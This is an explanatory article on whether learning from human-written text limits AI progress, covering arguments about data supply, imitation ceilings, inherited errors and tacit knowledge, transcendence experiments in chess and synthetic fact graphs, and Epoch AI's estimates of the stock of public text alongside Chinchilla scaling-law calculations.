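# Limits of learning from human knowledge as a possible cause of a plateau in AI progress

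## What is the claim that human knowledge limits AI?

A language model is a program that produces text by estimating, from the words so far, which word is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all use language models. These models learn mostly from text that people wrote, such as books, web pages, scientific papers, forum posts and computer code. Some researchers and commentators infer that human knowledge limits this kind of AI. They expect progress to level off as models approach the limit of what people have written down, however much money and computing power developers use.

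A "human ceiling" is the supposed limit that human knowledge places on AI, and a "plateau" is a lasting fall in the rate of improvement. Whether AI has reached a plateau depends on the measure used. A model's prediction error could stop falling while its exam scores kept rising, and it could reach the maximum exam scores without making any real discoveries.

### How developers build a language model

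The first and largest stage is pretraining. Developers gather a huge collection of mostly human-written text and split it into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. The model predicts each next token, and a training procedure compares the prediction with what the human author wrote, then adjusts the model's parameters to make the author's token slightly more probable. Parameters are the billions of internal numbers that determine the model's output. Nothing in this stage checks whether a sentence is true. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but has not been specifically trained to answer questions.

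*2025 LLM Year in Review*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025), lists two stages of training that had become standard after pretraining by the start of 2025. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. The second is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. During 2025, laboratories added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task, an automatic check determines whether the result is right, and training strengthens whatever led to right results. Any such means of telling right answers from wrong ones is called a verifier.

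Developers use scaling laws to help decide how large a model to build. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that relates a model's performance to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large group of experts, states that ten times the computing power tends to bring a predictable gain, and that this has held across a millionfold range of model sizes. Each further gain requires ten times as much computing power as the last. Scaling laws describe past results and may fail outside the range in which they have been tested. They also predict technical scores rather than usefulness. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied.

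### Large models as cultural technologies

The best-known statement of the general view is *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), which the political scientist Henry Farrell, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans published in *Science*. Gopnik uses "cultural technology" to mean a way to access information that other people have created. Her examples, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, include writing, print, libraries, search engines and Wikipedia. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) had already counted language models as cultural technologies in *Imitation versus Innovation*.

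Farrell and colleagues distinguish between discovering knowledge and transmitting it. People perceive a changing world, form ideas about it, revise those ideas as evidence comes in and set themselves new goals. Cultural technologies then transmit the results from one person to another, and Farrell and colleagues argue that this is all large models do. On their account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants who wrote such letters. They argue that more data and computing power will make models better at transmitting knowledge but will not enable them to discover it. Gopnik supports the distinction with her research on children. In a profile by the Templeton Foundation, she says that four-year-olds are very good at thinking of something new when a situation demands it, and that large models are "terrible" at it.

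This limit is less strict than it first appears. Farrell and colleagues also compare models to market prices, which combine what millions of buyers and sellers know into a number that none of them could have worked out alone. They accept that a model might find patterns in human writing that no single person has seen. They also accept that an artificial system could one day seek truth as people do, since human brains already do so. They deny only that large models are such systems.

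Farrell and Shalizi restated the position in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology*. They describe language models as "coarse-grainings" of their training text, or simplified summaries that keep the main patterns and lose detail. A statistical model tuned for good average performance gives up accuracy in rare situations to gain it in common ones, so it should do worst on anything truly new. This is closer to a testable claim than anything in the *Science* article, which is about what kind of thing a large model is and doesn't identify a score that should stop rising. The general view includes at least four different arguments, and separating them helps to identify such a score.

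### Four separate arguments

The simplest argument, the supply argument, is that useful human text is finite and larger models need more of it. In 2022, researchers at Google DeepMind found that developers should double the number of training tokens whenever they double the size of a model. Their model Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. In late 2023, the journalist Timothy B. Lee described these results in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, published in Understanding AI, and asked what would happen when the text ran out. One estimate at the time put that at around 2026.

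If the supply of human text is the limit, prediction error should flatten first. As developers added computing power, the error would fall by less than predicted from the old scaling laws. The argument fails if the error keeps falling as predicted without new human text, either because other material works as well or because models learn more from each document. Lee expected the second. A model often needs thousands of documents to begin to learn a topic, far more than a student does, and he thought that models that learn more efficiently might make the shortage "illusory".

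Lee had a different reason for expecting a plateau, which would hold even if the supply of text were endless. Suppose a physics student reaches the frontier of her subject after 20 textbooks. Reading another 180 will not give her a superhuman understanding of physics, because they mostly repeat what she knows. Lee suspected that models would likewise level off around human performance on many tasks, having reached the limits of human knowledge. This is the level argument, that an imitator cannot exceed what it imitates. If it is right, models' scores should improve more slowly as they approach people's scores.

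"Human level" can mean the level of the typical writer, the best expert or everything that people collectively know, and evidence against a ceiling at the first may not rule out a ceiling at the last. For example, a model that combined the knowledge of every specialist would have broader knowledge than any one person without containing any fact new to humanity. The clearest counterexample to a ceiling at the typical writer's level would be transcendence, where a model trained purely to imitate scores higher than all of its sources. Only a result that nobody already had would refute a ceiling at collective human knowledge.

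Some people base the level argument on the design of the networks. If a model can only interpolate, meaning blend patterns it has already seen, then those patterns limit it at any size. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) tests that premise on a task where interpolation provably scores 0%. A two-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind language models, scored up to 100%, so the design allows a model to go beyond its examples. Transformers often do interpolate when interpolation works, according to the same paper. The task was also purpose-built, so the result doesn't show how far a model trained on human writing goes beyond the people who wrote it.

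The third argument is that models inherit human errors. Pretraining rewards a model for matching what people write, and people write much that is false or contradicts something else they wrote. Independent errors tend to cancel out when a model learns from many writers, but errors that many writers share do not. Farrell and colleagues attribute models' tendency to invent facts to the same cause, since the models "have no conception of truth and falsity".

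Text that is common in the training data can also lead a model to answer a different question from the one it was asked. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, cite a case in which a user told GPT-4o that someone had put a dead cat into a box with a nuclear isotope, and asked for the probability that the cat was alive a day later. GPT-4o answered 50%, as in the many discussions of Schrödinger's thought experiment, where the cat starts out alive.

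If this argument is right, accuracy should keep rising on questions that most writers get right and stay flat on questions that most get wrong, so an average over both could hide the plateau. A model that dropped a widespread falsehood without anyone correcting it would be strong evidence against the argument. Collins and Thorne are running a roughly similar test. In April 2025 they asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, and all of them answered no. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had just announced a large research effort on the causes of autism, which could change the balance of published text, and Collins and Thorne plan to keep asking the question. If the answers shifted with the volume of writing while the quality of the evidence stayed the same, that would show that the models inherit their answers from what people write.

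The fourth argument concerns missing experience. Much knowledge was never written down, and some can only be gained by acting in the world. Lee notes that Edison tried 1,600 materials in his search for a light-bulb filament and could not have learned the outcome by reading. Lee also cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that much economically useful knowledge is scattered across the heads and private records of millions of people. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) similarly observes that the knowledge of language models appears "disembodied", without a basis in sensing and moving, whereas children learn to speak through constant exchange with other speakers.

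Under this argument, exam scores could keep rising for years, since exams mostly test what somebody has written down. Progress would level off in laboratory work, in running an organisation, or in discoveries that an experiment has to confirm. An AI system that succeeded at such work after learning from text alone would refute the argument. If it succeeded after practice with real instruments, that would support the claim that relying on human text limits AI, but the practice would also have removed the limit.

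### Judgement and socialisation

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, and Simon Thorne, a computer scientist, have worked out the fullest version of the missing-experience argument. It concerns tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up from one another without spelling it out. Collins once sent a group of gravitational-wave physicists a competently written paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard method of detecting the waves. The physicists declined to pursue it because they had never heard of the journal or the author and recognised a familiar type of crank paper. Collins and Thorne argue that such judgements come from apprenticeship and from conversation within small, closed groups of experts, which language models don't take part in. A model could count citations instead, but a purely statistical filter would also reject every radical idea that later proved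 right.

Their second example is a type of gas laser. Early builders who worked from the circuit diagram tended to stand a heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers failed. Builders who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down just above the electrode, which kept the connecting lead short, and their lasers could work. The reason, the lead's electrical inductance, became common knowledge and entered the literature only later. Written knowledge lags behind practice, and the gap never closes because new practice keeps arriving. A Cardiff Metropolitan University press statement, *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), extends the point in describing a further paper by the two and their colleagues. According to the statement, people learn from an early age to judge when evidence is sufficient and when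 to admit that they do not know, while models have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer regardless.

Collins and Thorne conclude from this that models seem to get cleverer mainly because human writing does, and that they will not exceed human understanding. Their evidence is a variation on the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three boxes, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant doubles the chance of winning a car by switching to the third. They set the game after an apocalypse. In late April 2025, all 20 models they asked advised switching, while all ten people whose replies they counted considered that a survivor might prefer the goat.

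The contrast is striking, but it is not strong enough evidence for the conclusion. The paper excludes four of the 14 human replies, two of them because they gave no explanation. It also predicts that models will pass within a year or two, once people have discussed the puzzle in print, so a later pass would fit its account as well as the original failure did. Testing newer models on unpublished puzzles could decide the matter, and the paper reports one such test that is awkward for its argument. ChatGPT had once failed a version of the problem with glass doors. After it had learned to cope with that version, Collins tried an unpublished twist in which the doors were opaque but the goats had fouled the floor on the way to their boxes. ChatGPT dealt with it perfectly. How it did so "remains a puzzle", according to the paper.

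Collins and Thorne allow two possible exceptions to their argument. Models that can follow speech might one day join expert communities, though they would need the ordered upbringing that a human apprentice gets. And in fields where everyone agrees on the rules and research consists of solving set puzzles, they see no reason why machines couldn't contribute to the most advanced work.

### The reply that training has changed

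The most common answer to all four arguments is that developers no longer train models on human text alone. In a passage that Willison quotes, Karpathy says that models trained against automatic checks develop their own problem-solving strategies, such as breaking a task into intermediate steps, and that this training used computing power originally intended for pretraining. He credits it with most of the progress of 2025. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article about the international report, also says that improvements increasingly come from work done after pretraining.

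The reply answers some of the four arguments better than others. A verifier eases the supply problem by providing a new training signal that requires no new human prose. It can also reward a solution that no person has written, which bears on the level argument. It can correct a shared error, but only on questions it can check. It helps least with missing experience, because running a program's tests gives a system only narrow contact with the world. For that reason, some researchers, including Richard Sutton and David Silver, want systems to learn mainly from their own experience.

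Farrell and colleagues tried to answer this reply in advance. They pointed out that tens of thousands of people rate model outputs, and that even the newer models that reason step by step usually begin from a conversation with a human user. This shows how much human judgement still goes into the models, but it does not address rewards that come from a proof checker. A stronger argument for their side is that reinforcement learning builds on pretraining. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka writes in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that pretraining is "still the required foundation for everything". Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model abilities that its base model lacked or makes it more reliable at using those it already had.

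## Can a model trained to imitate people outdo them?

How much reinforcement learning needs to add depends on how far imitation alone can go. The level argument, that a model can't outperform the sources it imitates, is false as a general rule, since researchers have built models that imitate a set of sources and outscore every one of them. Whether a model can do this depends on whether its sources make different mistakes and know different things. Under some conditions, imitation makes a model worse than a typical source.

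### The definition of transcendence

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, define the term by comparing test scores. Suppose that k sources answer questions, and that a reward measures how good each answer is, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward R of a source is its average score over the questions in a test. A model that learned only by imitating the sources shows transcendence if

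R(model) > max { R(source 1), R(source 2), …, R(source k) }

The model must therefore beat the best source over the test as a whole.

The economist Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, lists four senses in which a model could be superhuman. Its errors might be smaller than those of the average person, an answer averaged over everybody, the best single person, or whoever does best on each question. Transcendence matches the third sense. The fourth is much harder to achieve, because the model then competes with a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on insects. It also comes closest to testing whether people's collective knowledge limits the model.

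Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that imitates its sources exactly cannot outperform the best of them if every source is equally likely to answer every question. If 60% of the sources say that the capital of Switzerland is Bern and 40% say that it is Zurich, a perfect learner with unlimited data will answer Bern 60% of the time and Zurich 40% of the time. Its expected reward is the average of the sources' rewards, which cannot exceed the best source's reward, so the level argument is correct under these conditions.

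*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outdo the people it imitates. In skill denoising, people make different mistakes, which cancel out. In skill selection, people specialise in different subjects, and the model's answers on each subject come mainly from those who know it. In skill generalisation, the model combines facts from different people to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

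### Chess models that outplay their sources

Denoising requires a change in how the model chooses its answers. A setting called temperature controls how it picks each token. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each token as often as its estimated probability implies. Close to 0, it almost always picks the most probable token. The imitator in the example would then answer Bern almost every time, in effect taking a majority vote among its sources.

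In *Transcendence*, a blog post about the research, Zhang and Malach (2024) compare this to a beginner who plays chess in front of an auditorium of weak players and always makes the move most of them shout. Each player in the audience will probably blunder once or twice in a game, but most of them will not blunder at the same moment.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess games from the website Lichess, which recorded about a billion games from January to October 2023. They trained small transformers, with 50 million parameters each, to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The models received the moves and the result, but never the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model learned only from players rated no higher than a set cap, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500. The average player is rated around 1500. To rate the trained models, the researchers had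 each one play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500, above every player whose games they had learned from. The gain came from a small number of positions. In 100 games by the model with the cap of 1000, the low temperature raised its estimated chance of winning only from 37.8% to 40% on average, but by more than five percentage points in some positions. This fits the explanation that weak players play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, and that a vote removes the blunders.

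The model with the cap of 1500 did not outplay the people it learned from. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in its training data. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same does not hold between 1500 and 2000. In positions common enough to compare, they found that players' choices varied less as the cap rose. The network itself may also explain the result. All three models ended up at about the same strength, so a network this small, which was not shown the board, may have been unable to do much better on any data.

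Maia 1, a chess program with a different type of network, shows the jump at lower ratings too. It learned from players rated 1100 to 1200, and Zhang and Malach report that it also plays at about 1500.

The chess experiment shows that an imitator can sometimes beat its sources. It is much weaker evidence that an imitator could beat experts, because the successful models only reached the level of an average player, and the effect disappeared once the training data included players of that level. Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert. They also found that several language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages better at a low temperature. They compared each model with itself at other temperatures, not with the people who wrote its training text, so the result supports denoising in language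 but does not demonstrate transcendence.

### Independent and shared errors

A vote helps only if the voters make different mistakes. Suppose that 101 writers answer a yes-or-no question, and that each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that a majority of them, at least 51, are right is about 98%. A model that always gave the writers' most common answer would therefore be right on about 98% of such questions.

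Now suppose that 60% of the writers share one false belief, perhaps because they learned it from the same textbook, while the other 40% know the right answer. A model that gave each answer as often as the writers do would be right 40% of the time. If it always gave the most common answer, it would always be wrong. Adding more writers would only make the wrong result more certain, whereas it would push the accuracy of the vote towards 100% if their errors were independent.

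On an exam with equal numbers of both kinds of question, a model that copied the writers' proportions would score 50%, and one that always gave the most common answer would score 49%. The two scores would be nearly the same even though the second model would be almost perfect on one half of the exam and useless on the other.

Imitation with majority voting thus removes independent errors but reinforces shared ones. A model cannot tell a popular mistake from a well-known fact by how many people state it. To correct the mistake, it needs another signal, such as a check that developers apply after pretraining.

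Abreu and colleagues showed how powerful voting can be when errors are independent. They took a graph built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and replaced its names with invented ones so that no model could have seen the facts before. The new graph had about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts of the form "the place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss". They then created simulated sources. Each source held the correct version of some facts and a corrupted version of the rest, with one entity swapped for another of the same type, such as one country for another. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on short paragraphs generated by these sources.

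With 100 sources, each right on only 20% of the facts, the model completed over 80% of the facts correctly. This was possible because the right answer only had to be the most common one. On a typical fact, about 20 sources gave the right answer, while the other 80 were split among many different wrong ones. The low temperature was again essential, since at a temperature of 1 the model was about as accurate as its individual sources.

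The simulation drew every error at random, which ensured that the errors were scattered. Human writers read the same books and copy from one another, and Abreu and colleagues accept that non-experts often share misconceptions. The jump from 20% to 80% is therefore a best case for denoising, and ordinary text probably gives a smaller gain.

### Learning from the right specialist

A shared misconception does less damage if the people who hold it seldom write about the subject. A model learns from texts, so someone who writes three articles influences it more than someone who writes one. In the example of the false belief, suppose the 40% who know better each write three times as much on the question as the others. Then 120 of every 180 texts would be right, and the most common answer would be correct.

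Abreu and colleagues state this idea as a theorem about two sources, a and b. If a model that reproduces the mixture of their answers is to beat them both, then

E[(r(a, x) − r(b, x)) × (g(a, x) − g(b, x))] > 0

Here x is a question from the test, r(a, x) is the expected reward of source a on that question, and g(a, x) is the probability that a text about it comes from source a. E is the average over the whole test. In words, the source that does better on a question must also tend to write more about it.

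The proof starts from the model's reward on each question, which is an average of the two sources' rewards, weighted by how much each source writes. For the model to beat either source over the test, the other source must on average do better on the questions where it supplies the text. Adding the requirements for beating a and beating b gives the condition.

Suppose a lawyer and a doctor each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each scores 60%. If the lawyer writes 80% of the legal texts a model learns from, the doctor writes 80% of the medical texts, and each writes the rest of the other's, the model scores 78%, since 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. It beats both even without sampling at a low temperature, because most of the texts in each field come from the person who knows it better. If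 both write equally about everything, the model scores 60%, as they do. If each writes 80% of the texts in the other's field, it scores only 42%.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee that the model will outdo its best source, because selection produces transcendence only when different sources are best at different things. If the lawyer were right 90% of the time on every subject and the doctor 30%, and the lawyer wrote 80% of all the texts, the condition would hold, but the model would score 78%, well below the lawyer's 90%.

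In their experiment on selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the invented facts into 5,000 clusters, which served as fields of expertise. Each source knew either 1% or 10% of all the facts, concentrated in certain clusters. The researchers also varied how strictly the sources kept to what they knew. The model's accuracy rose steadily as the sources wrote less outside their fields, and came close to perfect when there were enough sources and each wrote mostly within its expertise.

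This result is impressive given how little the sources knew, but it does not fully test the problem of shared errors. By the researchers' description, they corrupted each source's facts separately, so the simulation included no falsehood shared by most of the sources. The result shows that a model can combine the knowledge of many narrow specialists, but not how well selection works when a false belief is widespread.

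Cunningham expects selection to work for language models because people tend to write about what they know. He expects it to fail on conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience, where the people who write most may be the least accurate. In October 2023 he asked GPT-4 about the characteristics of Virgos and got a matter-of-fact list of personality traits. Most writing about Virgos comes from people who believe in astrology, so a model that imitates the usual writer on each subject will describe Virgos as a believer would.

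Cunningham's formal model adds two conditions. In it, people observe the answers to some questions and guess the rest, while a computer learns only from what they write down. If people record only part of what they have observed, the computer does worse than they do on everything else, which supports the argument from missing experience. If people write confidently about everything, including their guesses, Cunningham conjectures that the computer will learn the average of their beliefs. It would then do worse than each person on the questions whose answers that person had observed.

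### Combining what different people know

Denoising and selection both require that some source already has the right answer. Cunningham's model also shows how an imitator could answer a question that none of its sources could answer. Suppose u, v and w are unknown numbers. Anna observes that u + v + w = 8 and u − v + w = 4, so she can work out that v = 2. Ben observes that u + v + w = 8 and u + v − w = 6, so he can work out that w = 1. Neither can calculate u − v − w. A computer that learned from both records could work out that u = 5 and therefore that u − v − w = 2.

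Cunningham suggests that a language model might do something similar when it translates between two languages and no one person speaks both, though he knew of no confirmed case. Such a translation would go beyond what any one person knows, but it would still follow from facts that people had already recorded.

Abreu and colleagues tested whether a language model could make such combinations. They asked questions that required two facts, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film had received. In the hardest cases, different sources held the two facts, and no source had both. They trained a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on six million paragraphs of single facts. To teach the format, they added 80,000 two-step facts, each within a single source's knowledge.

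The model learned the single facts almost perfectly but correctly answered only 34% of the two-step questions that crossed between sources. Always giving the most common answer for each type of question would have scored 20%. When the researchers reworded the single facts in several ways, the score rose to 37%. It passed 60% when they let the model use chain of thought, writing out intermediate steps before giving the final answer. Once the model had written the screenwriter's name, it only had to select a single fact that one of the sources had, instead of generalising.

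Abreu and colleagues explain the partial success by assuming that training favours simple solutions. A network could store every two-step answer separately, or it could store the single facts once and learn a rule for chaining them. The second solution is simpler if two-step examples outnumber single facts by enough to offset the added complexity of the rule. The experiment seems to have met this condition, with 80,000 two-step examples and about 54,500 single facts. Yet without chain of thought, the model failed on about two-thirds of the questions. Either the rule is hard for a transformer to learn, or the preference for simplicity is weaker than Abreu and colleagues assume.

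The experiment shows that imitation can produce answers that no source had, but unreliably. Even the successful answers only chained together facts from the training text, using a rule that the text had demonstrated. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework does not cover "skill discovery", so it offers little evidence about whether an imitator could acquire an ability entirely absent from its sources.

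Cunningham suggests that a model could also outdo people by using their tacit knowledge. People can often recognise good writing or a beautiful picture without being able to produce one. A model that learned to predict their judgements could search for the text or picture they would rate most highly. He cites research in which people preferred a model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. However, the researchers had trained that model on people's ratings of summaries, which goes beyond imitating what people write. Cunningham also warns that the human summarisers may not have been trying to meet the raters' standards.

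### Is predicting text harder than writing it?

Some researchers reject the level argument for a more general reason, arguing that predicting a text, which pretraining rewards, can require far more ability than writing it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI-risk researcher Yudkowsky (2023) gives the example of a web page that lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Anyone with a computer can write such a list by choosing the primes first. To predict it, a model would have to work out the primes from their product, which no known method can do in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer if the primes are large enough.

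Yudkowsky argues that much ordinary text is harder to predict than to write. A scientist writing a paper reports the result of an experiment, whereas a perfect predictor would have to work out the result before seeing it. A writer may also spend days on a passage that the model has to predict one token at a time, with limited computation for each.

To predict which mistake somebody will make, a model may also need to understand both the person and the subject better than that person does. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who accurately portrays a character's mistakes without being as prone to them herself. If he is right, a model could learn to reproduce human errors and still be able to avoid them.

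Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made a related argument in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel asked whether next-token prediction could only match human performance. Sutskever replied that one could ask a good enough model what a person with "great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do. Even if no such person existed, he said, the model could extrapolate from ordinary people. He reasoned that predicting people's words well requires understanding the thoughts, feelings and ideas behind them.

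*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, illustrates the point with the astronomer Tycho Brahe. In the late 1500s Brahe recorded the positions of the planets night after night, but he never found the laws of their motion. Suppose developers trained a model to predict each entry in his journal. Training would strengthen whatever parts of the model helped to predict where Mars would appear next, including any part that captured laws unknown to Brahe. The journal contains information about Mars as well as about Brahe, so his understanding does not limit what a model could learn from it.

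These examples show that the training objective does not limit models to human level. A real model may still not exceed that level, because training does not achieve everything it could reward. Perfectly predicting the list of primes, for example, would require factoring enormous numbers, and Yudkowsky accepts that GPT models obviously will not learn to do this. A model can fail on every such list and still predict the rest of the internet very well, since these lists make up a tiny share of the text. A critic in the comments under his essay objects that the best possible score on a task is a poor guide to the score a particular system will reach, which depends on the system's design and its limited computing resources.

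The Brahe example has the same problem. A note in the supplement cites studies in which language models trained on orbital trajectories failed to apply Newtonian mechanics. A model can apparently learn to continue an orbit without learning the law behind it. The supplement acknowledges that current models are "not quite there yet" in exceeding their teachers, though a later note reports early signs of new mathematical work by AI systems.

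Transformers can imitate superhuman skill when they have plenty of suitable examples. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* reports on chess models that learned from evaluations by Stockfish, which plays far better than any person. The largest models, with 270 million parameters, predicted the value of moves quite accurately in positions they had not seen, without searching through possible continuations. People also post the output of chess programs and scientific instruments online, so the text available for training doesn't only reflect human ability. But the researchers used 15 billion evaluations for chess alone, and few of the hard problems implicit in ordinary text come with nearly that many examples.

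Even if a model learned something that the people it learned from didn't know, an ordinary question might not bring it out. Cunningham imagines a model that has picked up a pattern in astronomical records that no astronomer has noticed. If the model is asked where Venus will be on 16 June, it should answer from the accepted theory, because astronomers usually do. But it should give the position that the hidden pattern implies if it is prompted with the opening words of an observation made on that date. Standard tests might also miss the improvement, since many of them are graded against human answers, and a model would lose marks where it was right and people were wrong.

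Sutskever said his argument requires the underlying network to be "smart enough" to extrapolate from ordinary people to an exceptional one. When Patel asked where the extra insight would come from, he said the data of regular people. That answer assumes a strong ability to generalise beyond the training text, which is in dispute. In a second interview with Patel, in November 2025, Sutskever suggested that inadequate generalisation may help explain why models do so much better on tests than in practical use.

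## Is human-written text running out?

Even a model that can outperform its human sources could stop improving if developers run out of new text to train it on. The risk depends on how much usable text exists compared with what developers already use, and on how much improvement is lost when the supply stops growing.

### The stock of public text

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated the stock of public text for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They revised the estimate heavily in 2024. They started with the part of the web that search engines index. They estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, with an average of about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about 4 bytes per token, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. To account for uncertainty, they ran simulations over plausible ranges for each figure,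 which gave a median of 510 trillion and a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They also made an upper estimate of 3,100 trillion tokens for everything people have put online, including posts that search engines cannot reach, based on the number of internet users and how much each one writes.

Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use only 10% to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance. They then multiplied the total by up to five, because developers can train on the same text more than once. Epoch AI puts the result at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This "effective" stock includes repeats, so the amount of distinct usable text is several times smaller.

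The estimate rose about thirtyfold in two years. In 2022 the same researchers put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and expected developers to use all of it by 2024. They had assumed that about half of all good training text had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later work showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated text, and that repeating text in training did little harm. Very little of the increase came from new writing, since Villalobos and colleagues think the indexed web grows by at most 10% a year.

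### When developers might use all of it

The largest training datasets had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year, and in 2024 they held around 10 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion. Growing at that rate from 10 trillion, the largest dataset would reach about 330 trillion tokens in 2028, roughly the whole effective stock. Villalobos and colleagues averaged this trend with a projection based on available computing power. Their median estimate for the year the stock would be fully used was also 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

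The date when the stock of human-written text runs out depends on how developers divide their computing power between the size of a model and the length of its training. For a fixed training budget, about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest prediction error. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers deliberately go far beyond this ratio, a practice called overtraining, because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run than a large one. Epoch AI calculated that training at five times the ratio would use up the stock by 2027, and at 100 times by 2025. One version of Llama 3 was trained at ten times the ratio. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) uses a figure of 600 tokens per parameter, 30 times the standard ratio, taken from the recent Chinese model DeepSeek V4.

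The forecast is hard to check. On the historical trend, the largest datasets would contain around 60 trillion tokens in 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that leading models train on "tens of trillions of tokens", which fits the trend. But it also says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their training datasets for several of their largest models. No published dataset size is close to 300 trillion tokens, so developers probably did not exhaust the stock by 2025, but outsiders cannot tell how close the leading laboratories are to doing so.

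Some researchers think the shortage has already begun. In December 2024 Sutskever said that AI had reached "peak data", which Stanford HAI explains as the claim that developers have exhausted the high-quality human text and web data for training large models. This can be true even if Epoch AI's estimate is right, because "high-quality" can mean a small fraction of the web. One heavily filtered public dataset, DCLM-Baseline, holds 3.8 trillion tokens, only about 1% of the web text it was selected from and a quarter of what Llama 3 used in 2024. The shortage also depends on how well models learn from text. Sutskever later complained that they generalise inadequately, and a model that generalised better would need less text.

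### How much more text would help

A shortage only matters if more text would make models much better. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the research behind Chinchilla, fitted a formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's prediction error, or loss. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token the author wrote, averaged over a large amount of text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A, B, a and b are positive constants that the researchers fitted to the runs.

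E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can know exactly which word an author will choose next. A/N^a is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the data term, B/D^b, is the extra error from training on limited text.

In the original fit, E is 1.69, A is 406.4, B is 410.7, a is 0.34 and b is 0.28. For the 15 trillion tokens that Llama 3 used, the data term is

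410.7 / (15 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 0.08

For 300 trillion tokens, the data term is about 0.04. Training on 20 times as much text therefore lowers the prediction error by less than 0.05, which is small compared with the 1.69 that no training can remove. Because b is small, each doubling of the text cuts the data term by only about 18%.

However, comparing the improvement with E makes it look less important than it is. A model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would have an error about 0.12 above E, and training it on 300 trillion tokens instead would remove about 40% of that gap. The formula also does not show how much a fall in prediction error matters in practice, since a small fall might come from learning something useful, such as how to follow a long argument.

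The constants are also less certain than they look. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original runs from a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting software had stopped before reaching the best values, and one of the original paper's lead researchers confirmed this. Their values are 1.82 for E, 2,085 for B and 0.366 for b. With these constants, the data term is about 0.03 at 15 trillion tokens and 0.01 at 300 trillion, so running out of text would matter less than the original fit implies.

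Neither fit is reliable for such large datasets. The longest of the original runs used 500 billion tokens, and 300 trillion is 600 times as many. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions got worse the further researchers extrapolated it to more computing power. The advice to increase parameters and tokens together is more reliable. As *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains, it depends only on a and b being nearly equal, which keeps the best ratio of tokens to parameters almost constant.

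### Larger models on a fixed amount of text

If developers have used all the text there is and can only make models bigger, D stays fixed in the formula while N grows. The size term shrinks towards zero, but the data term stays the same, so the error approaches a floor of E + B/D^b however much computing power developers use. With 300 trillion tokens and the original constants, this floor is about 1.73.

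Epoch AI estimates that larger models could still deliver gains equivalent to about a further hundredfold increase in computing power before progress levels off. A calculation with the original constants gives a similar figure.

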